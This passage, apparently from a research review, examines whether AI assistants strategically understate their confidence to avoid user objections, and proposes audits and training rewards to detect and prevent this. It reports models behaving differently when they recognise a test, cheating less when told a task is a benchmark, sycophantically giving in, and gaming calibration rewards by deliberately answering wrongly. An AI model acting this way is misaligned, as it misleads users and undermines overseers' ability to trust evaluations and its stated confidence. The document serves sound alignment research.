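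These results concern calibration and do not establish a confidence gap. Michael and colleagues did compare stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that the token probabilities tended to be higher. This difference does not by itself show that the models understated their held confidence, because they had usually reasoned in writing first, which inflates the token probability of the final answer. The researchers also left out 54 replies in which a model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. The study therefore provides little evidence about hedges that models add unprompted.

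*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found less underconfidence. On its standard tasks, Claude's stated confidence averaged 0.025 below its accuracy, while the other 11 models' averaged 0.10 to 0.41 above theirs. On hard tasks, all 12 were overconfident, Claude by 0.20. Claude's underconfidence on the standard tasks also varied with the question. Its estimated chance of success was 0.08 below its accuracy when based on ratings of its ability and 0.17 below when based on ratings of effort.

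### A fall in confidence without disagreement

One small study found that a model's stated confidence fell when a user kept asking about an answer. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 questions and followed each with four requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", without disputing the answer. On open-ended questions, Claude's stated confidence fell from about 87% to 78% over the five turns. Across all questions, the other two models' confidence changed by less than one percentage point.

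When Claude instead answered the same question in five separate conversations, its confidence hardly changed, so something about the continuing conversation seems to have lowered it. Repeated requests for reasons might suggest that the user has doubts, so the drop could be a response to expected pushback. Harshavardhan suggests that models may have absorbed norms of humility from human conversation, which could happen without training that rewards humility.

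The evidence is thin, because each model received only 15 questions in this condition, five of them open-ended. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points across all 15, and nearly all of that drop came from the five open-ended questions. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which could have prompted doubt. The open-ended questions had no single correct answer, so 78% confidence may have been more reasonable than 87%.

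The timing does not fit strategic hedging well either. Confidence was highest in the first answer, where hedging before any pushback should appear. On factual and technical questions, all three models stated roughly 98% to 100% confidence and barely changed it.

### Most wrong answers carry no hedge

*Wrong with Confidence* found that about three quarters of the wrong answers in its experiments had no hedge. This suggests that assistants don't commonly hedge to protect themselves from objections, since wrong answers would be a good place to do so. The wording of the five open-weight models was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56).

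The researchers also removed a crucial detail from each question. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39% to 52%. But the share of wrong answers that the models hedged rose only from 22% to 27%, an increase that could be due to chance.

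When the question was clear, the models hedged 8.2% of their right answers. Even if every one of those hedges understated the model's confidence, strategic hedging could have affected at most 1 in 12 right answers. This limit applies only when a user asks a single question and gives no sign of being argumentative. The system prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedges.

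A model that is willing to guess may still hedge, so guessing is limited evidence against hedging. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro give no credit for "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while abstaining scores 0. But "I think it's B" normally earns the same mark as "B", so this scoring discourages abstaining without discouraging hedges. The models that kept answering under Wang and colleagues' penalties could also have worded their guesses tentatively.

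### Other reasons for a hedge

Even when a hedge understates a model's confidence, the cause may be something other than expected pushback, such as instructions in the prompt. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), three small commercial models answered 100 questions with different additions to the prompt. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, also rated the hedging in every answer, including its own, from 0 to 4.

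| Addition to the prompt | Subjective questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats and nuance | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| None | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demands a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

A sentence in the prompt can therefore have a large effect on hedging, and an operator's system prompt may well do the same without the user seeing it. The experiment also suggests that easy factual questions are a poor way to study hedging, because the average was only 0.07, which left almost no hedging to explain.

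Hedges on subjective questions may not express uncertainty. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), a study of questions about human rights, uses "hedging" to mean mentioning an opposing view to avoid committing to yes or no. A model could do this to remain neutral, however confident it was.

Developers may also train models to be cautious about medical, legal or dangerous subjects. In another part of *Wrong with Confidence*, the models answered questions such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia. They were no less likely to include a safety warning when the user claimed to be a physician or a researcher. This result suggests that some caution depends on the subject rather than on who is asking, although a safety warning is not the same as a hedge.

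A model can learn to understate what it knows even from training that contains no factual questions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained one version of each model on reactions written from the perspective of someone who believes they are incapable, and another on reactions from someone who believes they are capable.

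The two versions answered about equally many factual questions correctly when they didn't have the option of saying "I don't know". When they did, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. It was also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong. The same training therefore led the model to understate what it knew before an objection and to give up after one, although nothing rewarded it for avoiding objections. If some assistants both hedge and capitulate more than others, a modest character could explain both.

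The explanations make different predictions about a user who seems more likely to object, provided that the model's held confidence stays the same.

| Explanation | Where hedges should appear | Confidence gap with a more argumentative user |
|---|---|---|
| Real doubt | Where held confidence is low | Stays near zero |
| Caution or neutrality about a subject | On medical, legal or contested questions | Unchanged |
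| Instructions | Where the prompt asks for caution | Unchanged, unless the prompt mentions such users |
| Compressed confidence scale | On easy questions, with overstatement on hard ones | Unchanged |
| Modest character | Across subjects and users | Unchanged |
| Imitation of human politeness | Where people would soften their wording | May become more negative, even before preference training |
| Strategic hedging | Where firm answers drew objections during training | Becomes more negative because training rewarded it |

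Politeness is the hardest alternative to rule out, because researchers would need to compare the assistant with the model before preference training to tell whether it hedges by imitation or because hedging was rewarded. The other explanations could be mistaken for strategic hedging if researchers compared different questions. For example, users may well dispute medical and political answers more often than most, and developers have other reasons to train caution on those subjects. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question across users.

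## How could an audit detect strategic hedging?

Tests on a finished assistant can show whether it understates its confidence more when the user seems likely to object. To find out whether the rewards used in training caused this behavior, researchers have to train copies of a model under different rewards.

### Asking the same question twice

The audit needs questions that the model can reliably answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, a study of reasoning models that side with mistaken users, Duszenko (2026) asked each question ten times without pressure and kept those the model got right more than half the time. An audit for understatement needs a stricter cut-off, such as nine times in ten, because a model that is right only six times in ten should hedge. The questions must also be ones on which the assistant might hedge, and assistants rarely hedge on easy facts. One solution is for the user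 to make the same mistaken remark in every version of the question, so that the assistant always has to contradict the user.

The auditor then asks the model each question in two fresh conversations that differ only in a cue about the user. In one, the system prompt includes a statement that this user replies "Are you sure?" to every answer, right or wrong. In the other, the statement is that the user replies "Thanks" to every answer. Neither cue is evidence about whether the first Tour de France was in 1903. "People often dispute the answer to this one" would be a bad cue, because it implies that the question is harder than it looks, and an honest model might lower its confidence in response.

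Cues like these are precise but artificial. In a more natural version, the user would dispute an earlier answer on an unrelated subject, but the model might treat the dispute as evidence that it is performing badly. Both versions are worth running, with several wordings of each, because a result from one wording may not hold for others.

Researchers record the model's answer before the user replies. People who don't know which cue the model saw then rate how confident the answer sounds. The researchers also measure held confidence in each conversation, with the cue still in place, using more than one measure. If the cue changes the answer itself, the two confidence figures refer to different answers, so those cases should be counted separately.

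### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the audit produces these averages, with held confidence measured by repeated sampling.

| User | Stated confidence | Held confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "Thanks" | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| Replies "Are you sure?" | 0.83 | 0.90 | −0.07 |

Stated confidence falls by 0.07, but held confidence falls by 0.01, so the gap widens by only 0.06. This change will vary from question to question. If it has a standard deviation of 0.20, the number of questions needed to detect it is

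$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.20}{0.06}\right)^2 \approx 88$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 350 questions.

Some of the variation is measurement noise. If researchers estimate a held confidence of 0.9 from 20 repeats in each of the two conversations, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.095 from chance alone. More repeats would reduce this noise, so the test would need fewer questions. Requiring several measures of held confidence to agree means more questions are needed, because the test then has to succeed on each measure.

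With 88 questions, the margin of error is about 0.04 either way. A measured change of 0.06 would mean the true change is probably between 0.02 and 0.10. An audit of this size could not rule out mild hedging, because even if it measured no change, the gap could still have widened by about 0.04.

### Separating pushback from tone

A wider gap with the argumentative user could still have other causes, such as a reaction to rudeness. Testing other versions of the cue can help separate these causes.

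| Version | What the model is told about the user | Gap if the model hedges strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Dose–response | Disputes one, four or eight answers in ten, whether or not they are right | Widens at each step |
| No reply possible | Disputes every answer, but will read this one on a printed quiz card | Narrows or disappears |
| Rude | Insults the assistant but accepts every answer | Same as with the "Thanks" user |
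| Polite | Is courteous but disputes every answer | Widens |
| Checking | Looks up every answer and never replies | Same as with the "Thanks" user |

Every version uses the same questions to control for topic. The earlier incentive model gives a rough prediction for the dose–response version. With a penalty of 0.60, the best stated confidence falls by 0.03 for every ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of pushback. A real assistant may not follow this pattern, but if its gap is the same when the chance of a dispute is 10% as when it is 80%, it is probably reacting to the mere mention of disputes.

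If the hedging disappears in the quiz-card version, that would be good evidence that the model hedges because it expects a reply. Persistent hedging would be less informative, because a habit rewarded in training can continue where it no longer helps. An assistant that learned to hedge with irritable users may still do so when they cannot reply, since conversations without replies were rare in its training.

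### Testing whether reward taught the habit

To test the role of reward, researchers could train several copies of one model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Some copies would receive a reward for each reply on its own, and others for the whole dialogue. Within each group, simulated users would object to 10% of answers for some copies and 40% for others, regardless of whether the answers were right. The researchers would then compare the confidence gaps in the copies' first answers to new questions.

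If hedging is strategic, how often users object should affect it much more under whole-dialogue reward, as in the incentive model. If both groups hedge more when users object more often, something other than the later penalty is responsible.

This comparison could produce a model that hedges with everyone. To test for selective hedging, the researchers could make half of the simulated users brusque and have those users object more often. For a control copy, they would keep the same mix of styles and the same overall rate of objections, but make objections unrelated to style. Both copies would see equally many brusque users, so if only the first copy hedges more with them, it must have learned to do so from the link between style and objection.

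If the researchers design a reward that penalises firm answers when they meet an objection, the experiment can show only that a model can learn strategic hedging. To find out whether ordinary feedback would teach it, they need ratings from real people, or from a simulator such as the one Naous and colleagues built from ChatGPT logs. The copies might also learn to satisfy critics by apologising, which would remove the incentive to hedge in advance. In a useful variation, a fixed model would write every reply after the first, so the copies could change only their opening answers.

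Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds, because even runs with the same training setup can produce models that behave differently. Testing just one model from each condition on thousands of questions would measure the difference between those two models precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the reward caused that difference.

### Planting the fault on purpose

Researchers should test whether an audit can detect strategic hedging before trusting it when it finds none. They can fine-tune a model to state lower confidence whenever the user seems argumentative, without changing its answers, and then give it to auditors who do not know which model they have. They could train different copies to lower their stated confidence by 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 to find the smallest reduction the audit detects.

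Auditors should also give some copies of the model faults that the audit ought to ignore. One copy might hedge equally with everyone. Another might become less sure of its answers when the user is argumentative, so that both its actual confidence and the confidence it states fall. If the audit flags either copy, it is measuring something other than strategic hedging.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent for this check. It describes an open-source tool for measuring how often and how severely a model shows a behaviour that the researcher specifies. The tool's evaluations reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned. However, a planted habit may be easier to find than one that developed during normal training, so an audit's success rate on planted hedges is an upper limit on how well it would detect hedges learned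 in normal training.

### What internal detectors have achieved

Some researchers have tried to detect sycophancy from a model's activations. Their results give an idea of how well similar methods might work for hedging.

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, compare a model's internal response to a fact with its activations as it explains itself to a mistaken user. They first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Then they ask the model neutral questions about whether a claim is correct, and find the direction in these features that best separates true claims from false ones. This gives two scores for each question:

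$$H = T - F$$

Here $T$ measures how far the features point towards "true" when the model reads the right answer in a neutral prompt. $F$ is the same measure, averaged while the model writes an explanation for a user who has confidently given a wrong answer. A high $H$ should indicate that the model recognises the truth but is arguing for something else.

The researchers tested how well $H$ identified the replies that sided with the user. Their baseline was the probability the model gave, before it wrote anything, to the verdict that the user was right relative to the verdict that the user was wrong.

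| Model | AUROC of $H$ | 5th to 95th percentile | AUROC of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.73 | 0.69 to 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.45 |

Scores were similar, from 0.55 to 0.74, when the researchers looked only at cases where the probe indicated that the model knew the right answer. Only the Gemma result is strong. The baseline is easy to beat because it did no better than chance. On Qwen, it was wrong slightly more often than right, and reversing it would have matched the new method's 0.55.

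An audit for hedging would have to calculate $H$ differently. Shiromani and colleagues rescale $T$ and $F$ to each average zero over the test set, so $H$ also averages zero however a model behaves. $H$ can therefore be used to rank replies, but not to tell whether a model understates its confidence overall. Researchers could instead rescale the scores once, across friendly and argumentative users together, then compare the average $H$ for the two groups.

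More basically, the direction may not represent belief. Shiromani and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on one prompt template may pick up features of the template. In an audit, the probe's estimate might similarly depend on the cue about the user. Suppose the estimate drops from 0.91 to 0.80 with the argumentative user, while the model's accuracy and its agreement across repeated samples stay the same. If the model states a confidence of 0.83, it would appear to overstate its confidence by 0.03, and the audit would miss the hedge. Researchers can test for this by checking, on questions with known answers, whether the probe's estimates match accuracy equally well for both users.

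Duszenko's method finds the point in a model's written reasoning where it commits to the user's mistake. The user mentions a personal stake in the subject, then asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer. After the model's reasoning reaches that answer, Duszenko restarts it 20 times from just before a given sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 16 of the first set and 5 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence has lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points. Duszenko calls a sentence a "sycophantic anchor" if it lowers accuracy by at least 50 points.

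In four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, probes were 74% to 85% accurate at telling these anchors apart from sentences that committed the model to the right answer, where guessing would be 50% accurate. At high levels of commitment, the probes also did better than classifiers that saw only the text. Other models trained on the activations predicted how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the user's, explaining up to 74% of the variation. Activations at the end of the prompt did not reveal which answer the model would choose, and the tendency to agree with the user built up as the model reasoned.

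The anchor labels may be noisy. In one model, Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but only about 140 pieces of reasoning contained strong anchors, which is around ten each. Accuracy can fall by 50 points at most twice before it has to recover, so either the model changed direction repeatedly or 20 restarts are too few to measure each sentence well.

Researchers could adapt the restarts to study hedging without a probe. If a model writes "this user may push back" while reasoning, they can restart it from before and after that sentence and compare the confidence it states in its final answers. This would test whether the thought affects how much the model hedges, at least for models that write such thoughts down.

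A detector trained on sycophancy may miss hedging entirely. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined two ways a model can give in after pushback. The model either accepted a false claim it had first corrected (the factual cases) or adopted the user's view after first taking a neutral position (the opinion cases). The table shows how well probes distinguished giving in from standing firm.

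| Model | Probe tested on the kind it was trained on | Probe tested on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.61 to 0.70 |

In Gemma, factual and opinion sycophancy seem to share much of their representation, but in Llama they do not. If a probe for factual sycophancy can fail on opinions, there is little reason to expect it to detect hedges that come before any objection. These probes also use activations from the end of the model's reply, so they may partly detect that the reply contains agreement, which is already visible in the text.

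Baez and colleagues controlled their comparison for topic, the wording of the pushback, the number of turns, the length of the conversation, whether the user asked a question, and whether the user wrote in the first person. They still expect that some irrelevant differences remain. An audit of hedging would need at least the same controls.

### What developers measure

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, covers an audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, one AI model probes Claude in a simulated situation, and another scores Claude's behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

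Two of these are closely related to strategic hedging. "Sycophancy" covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and "evasiveness on controversial topics" covers refusals and overly hedged answers to questions on socially or politically sensitive subjects. The evasiveness score could reflect some strategic hedging, but the test does not compare the hedge with how confident the model is or vary the chance that the user will object. A model that hedges because it is unsure could therefore receive the same score as one that hedges to avoid an argument.

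Anthropic also uses MASK, a benchmark that first elicits a model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or system prompt. An audit of hedging needs the same kind of paired comparison. But MASK counts contradictions, so a model that changed its answer from "it was 1903" to "I think it was 1903, but I may be wrong" would presumably pass. Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models, mainly because it more readily asserted falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt called for them.

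None of the behavioural audit's metrics or honesty tests in the system card measures hedging in anticipation of pushback, but some of Anthropic's internal methods might help. Anthropic gave an investigator model a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions, and had it look for differences between those descriptions and what Claude wrote. In some cases, an early version of Mythos 5.1 apparently considered a caveat important but left it out. An auditor could use the same method to look for replies that add a caveat even though the descriptions suggest that the model is sure of the answer and expects the user to argue. Because the descriptions may be inaccurate, the auditor would then check those cases with the paired test.

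Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where people sought personal guidance. Its classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude maintained its positions when challenged (quoted in Willison, 2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 38% of those on spirituality and 25% of those on relationships. Real conversations are less artificial than simulated ones, but a classifier that reads only text cannot measure the gap between a model's actual and stated confidence.

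Outside researchers can run similar audits with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. The researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model turns it into a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as sycophancy and deception. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes over 170 seeds, and researchers can add their own.

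Petri can already do most of what the paired test requires. According to Anthropic, its auditor can set the system message and roll back the conversation, so it could ask a question, rewind, change the cue about the user and ask again. Researchers would have to give the auditor a fixed script to make the comparison precise, because an auditor that improvises could change the tone or the question along with the cue. They would also have to add a measure of how confident the assistant actually is, since Petri's judge scores only the transcript.

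### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave differently than it would with real users, and recent models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's investigators found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

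Adding one sentence to a prompt can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison covers a single task, so the exact figures are tentative.

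If a model suspects a test equally often with both users, comparing the two removes some of the distortion. But the cue describing the user may itself raise suspicion. "This user replies 'Are you sure?' to every answer" is an odd line for a system prompt, and a model that notices this might state its confidence more candidly than it would to a real critic, so the audit would miss the hedge. Or it might infer that the examiner wants modesty, and the audit would find a hedge that real users never see. Researchers should therefore measure how often the model suspects a test under each cue, and distrust the comparison if the rates differ.

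Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made test conversations more realistic by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a classifier that rejected implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. The researchers tracked only awareness that the models put into words, so the effect on unspoken suspicion is unknown. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the software normally used with the model.

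A developer could also run the comparison in real use. Some assistants keep memories of past conversations, including disputes. The developer could recruit users who have had such disputes and randomly withhold the memory of the dispute from half of their conversations, so that similar users would appear argumentative to the assistant only in the other half. The developer could then compare the first answers in the two halves and rerun the same prompts repeatedly to measure the model's held confidence.

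## How can models be trained to state the confidence they hold?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that, in effect, forbid their models from hedging strategically. To train a model to follow such rules, developers need a reward that is highest when the model states the right level of confidence. Such rewards exist, but penalizing the model when users push back can distort them, and some encourage the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

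### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it describes deliberately vague or non-committal answers as epistemic cowardice when Claude gives them to avoid controversy or placate people. Claude can still be tactful and add appropriate caveats. For example, "I can see why 1905 seems right, but the first Tour de France was in 1903" is polite without understating Claude's confidence in the date.

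The word "deliberately" excludes hedging that a model can learn from its rewards without intending to placate anyone. A requirement to be calibrated covers this habit whatever its cause. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's list of honesty properties, which includes calibration.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company released the current version on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value requires a model to be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about. A model breaks this rule if it feigns doubt to avoid an argument or hides real doubt.

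In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty" among the rules in an earlier version of the spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. That is a reason to hedge answers that may be wrong, but not answers the model is sure of. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the current version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

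Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its models always follow its guidelines. Anthropic says that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that Claude may fall short of it. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the German news site KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

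The Brier score can serve as a reward if its sign is reversed, so that smaller errors earn more. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model states confidence $c$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(c-y)^2\right] = -p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

$$= -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The first term is highest when $c = p$, and the second does not depend on $c$. The reward is therefore highest when the model states the true probability.

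This result no longer holds if the reward also includes the pushback penalty from the earlier incentive model, $-qkc$. The best stated confidence then falls to $p - qk/2$. With $k = 0.60$ and $p = 0.90$, the model should state 0.87 to a user who objects 10% of the time and 0.78 to one who objects 40% of the time. Training would reward strategic hedging despite including a proper scoring rule.

Developers can reduce the distortion by giving the scoring rule more weight. Multiplying the Brier term by 5 shrinks the understatement to the argumentative user from 0.12 to 0.024. They can also remove the distortion by making the penalty for an objection the same however firmly the model answered. This is harder when the reward is a user's rating of the whole dialogue, because nobody knows how much of a low rating came from the firmness of the first answer. Other remedies, such as the agreement penalty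 of Shapira and colleagues and the reward-model correction of Fein and colleagues, act on the ratings.

A Brier reward also compares stated confidence only with whether the answer was right, not with the confidence the model holds. If a model gives the same answer in six out of ten fresh attempts but is right nine times in ten on such questions, the reward trains it to state 0.9. That helps users, but it creates a confidence gap of +0.3 when held confidence is measured by repeated attempts. The reward trains a model to state the confidence it holds only if that confidence is already well calibrated or becomes so during training.

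### Rewards that a model can game

Two methods from 2025 use proper scoring rules in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), by Damani and colleagues, gives the model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. *Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses a logarithmic rule, which gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. Both rules reward honest confidence, but the logarithmic one penalizes confident mistakes much more. A wrong answer stated at 0.99 confidence loses 0.98 points under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 1.0 the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so *Rewarding Doubt* limits how extreme the scores can be.

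The extra point in RLCR solves a problem that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call confidence reward hacking. Under the Brier reward alone, a model that reports honestly expects $-p(1-p)$. If it has a 60% chance of being right, that is −0.24. But if it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states zero confidence, it gets 0. It is perfectly calibrated and completely useless. With the extra point, honest reporting earns

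$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which increases with $p$, so the model always gains by giving its best answer.

The point for a right answer must be large enough relative to the penalty. If developers double the Brier penalty, honest reporting scores $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model then does better by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. With one point for a right answer and the ordinary logarithmic rule, the model does better by failing deliberately whenever $p$ is below about 0.65.

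Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on several of these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require combining information from several documents, and the altered version leaves out two of the documents at random. DeepMath contains mathematics problems.

| Reward | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, medium | Altered HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
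|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right answers plus logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

RLCR caused little or no loss of accuracy. On the altered HotpotQA, doubling its penalty caused a relative drop in accuracy of 16% on easy questions and 53% on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up mainly where it is likely to be wrong. Late in training, models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. But the double penalty had almost no effect on BigMath, a mathematics dataset, so a model doesn't always exploit an incentive to cheat.

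The logarithmic rule on its own also drove accuracy to almost zero. This result may not apply to *Rewarding Doubt*, because Tan and colleagues trained the model's answers and confidence together, whereas *Rewarding Doubt* treats accuracy as secondary to calibration. Developers should still check accuracy as well as calibration error, because a model can reduce its calibration error by becoming much less accurate.

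### Rewards that lean towards caution or assurance

Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming, using a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so it is worth answering only if you are more than $t$ sure. Across many quizzes with different values of $t$, stating a confidence of 0.8 is like agreeing to answer whenever $t$ is below 0.8 and to abstain otherwise. The model's reward is its average score across the quizzes, weighted however developers choose. Every reward that is safe from gaming has this form, apart from fixed bonuses that are at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

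The weights determine whether a model loses more reward for overstating its confidence or for understating it. RLCR gives less weight to quizzes with high thresholds, so errors of the same size in either direction lose the same amount. If the true probability is 0.8, stating 0.7 or 0.9 loses 0.01. A reward that weights all the quizzes equally loses 0.019 for stating 0.7 and 0.039 for stating 0.9. Both rewards are highest at 0.8, but equal weighting gives a model that cannot judge the probability exactly an incentive to err low.

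Training with rewards that penalized overstatement more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. Rewarding only right answers produced the most overconfidence. Qwen3 4B was an exception on DeepMath, apparently because many of its replies were badly formatted. RLCR and the equal-weight reward both gave good calibration on BigMath, so a reward that favors overstatement or understatement doesn't necessarily produce a large bias. In theory, the equal-weight reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, but on hard DeepMath problems Qwen 2.5 reached only 29.2% accuracy with it, compared with 39.8% with RLCR.

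An auditor who finds understated confidence should check which scoring rule the developer used. A reward biased towards caution could lower stated confidence for every user, including those unlikely to push back, and that would not be strategic hedging.

### Learning from a listener's reaction

Scoring rules usually require the model to state a number. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (*LACIE*, 2024) instead trained models on how convincing a simulated listener found their wording. LACIE is therefore an early example of training on an anticipated reaction, which is also how strategic hedging would arise.

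They had Mistral-7B write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model acted as the listener and accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers told it to ignore its own knowledge and removed the answer itself from the text, so it had to judge by the wording. They then ranked the outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
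2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Pairs of answers with different outcomes became training data for direct preference optimisation. This method uses only the order of the outcomes, but invented scores can illustrate what it encourages. In this example, a convincing answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while an unconvincing answer scores 0.5 if right and 1 if wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, a convincing version scores $p$ on average and an unconvincing one scores $0.5p + (1-p)$, so the convincing version is better only when $p$ is above two thirds. The model should therefore sound sure of its strong answers and doubtful about its weak ones, with some extra caution in between.

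People who did not know the answers judged just under 80 answers from a model before LACIE training and just under 80 after it. The number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers they accepted went from 31 to 30. Only five people took part, so this is weak evidence that LACIE never makes right answers less convincing. Training also made the Mistral base model decline 25% of questions instead of 1%. It mostly declined questions that the original model tended to get wrong, although the training data contained no examples of declining.

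Training with LACIE made the model more tentative when it was wrong, but the model could be brusque when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it gave the right answer with 100% confidence and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

Whether anticipating a reaction produces candour depends on what the reward does with that reaction.

| What earns the reward | What the model should learn |
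|---|---|
| The listener accepts the answer | To sound sure of everything |
| The listener accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | To sound sure when it is probably right |
| The user doesn't object, and objections to firm answers cost more | To hedge when an objection seems likely |

LACIE uses the second kind of reward. Suppose its listener could see the answers and tended to reject 1903, the correct year of the first Tour de France, because people commonly believed it was 1905. The reward would still be highest when the listener accepted the right answer, so the model would have reason to give a firmer or better-supported answer, and no reason to hedge. A reward encourages hedging only when it penalizes any objection, whether or not the answer was right. User ratings can do this, because the people who give them often don't know the right answer.

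### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

All of these methods require knowing which answers are right. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward that doesn't. The reward is taken from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Respondents score higher if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and also if their predictions are accurate.

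In the new method, the respondents are 64 replies by one model to the same true-or-false question, in a prompt that includes the user's opinion. The score for an answer is

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of replies that give it}}{\text{share that the replies predicted}}$$

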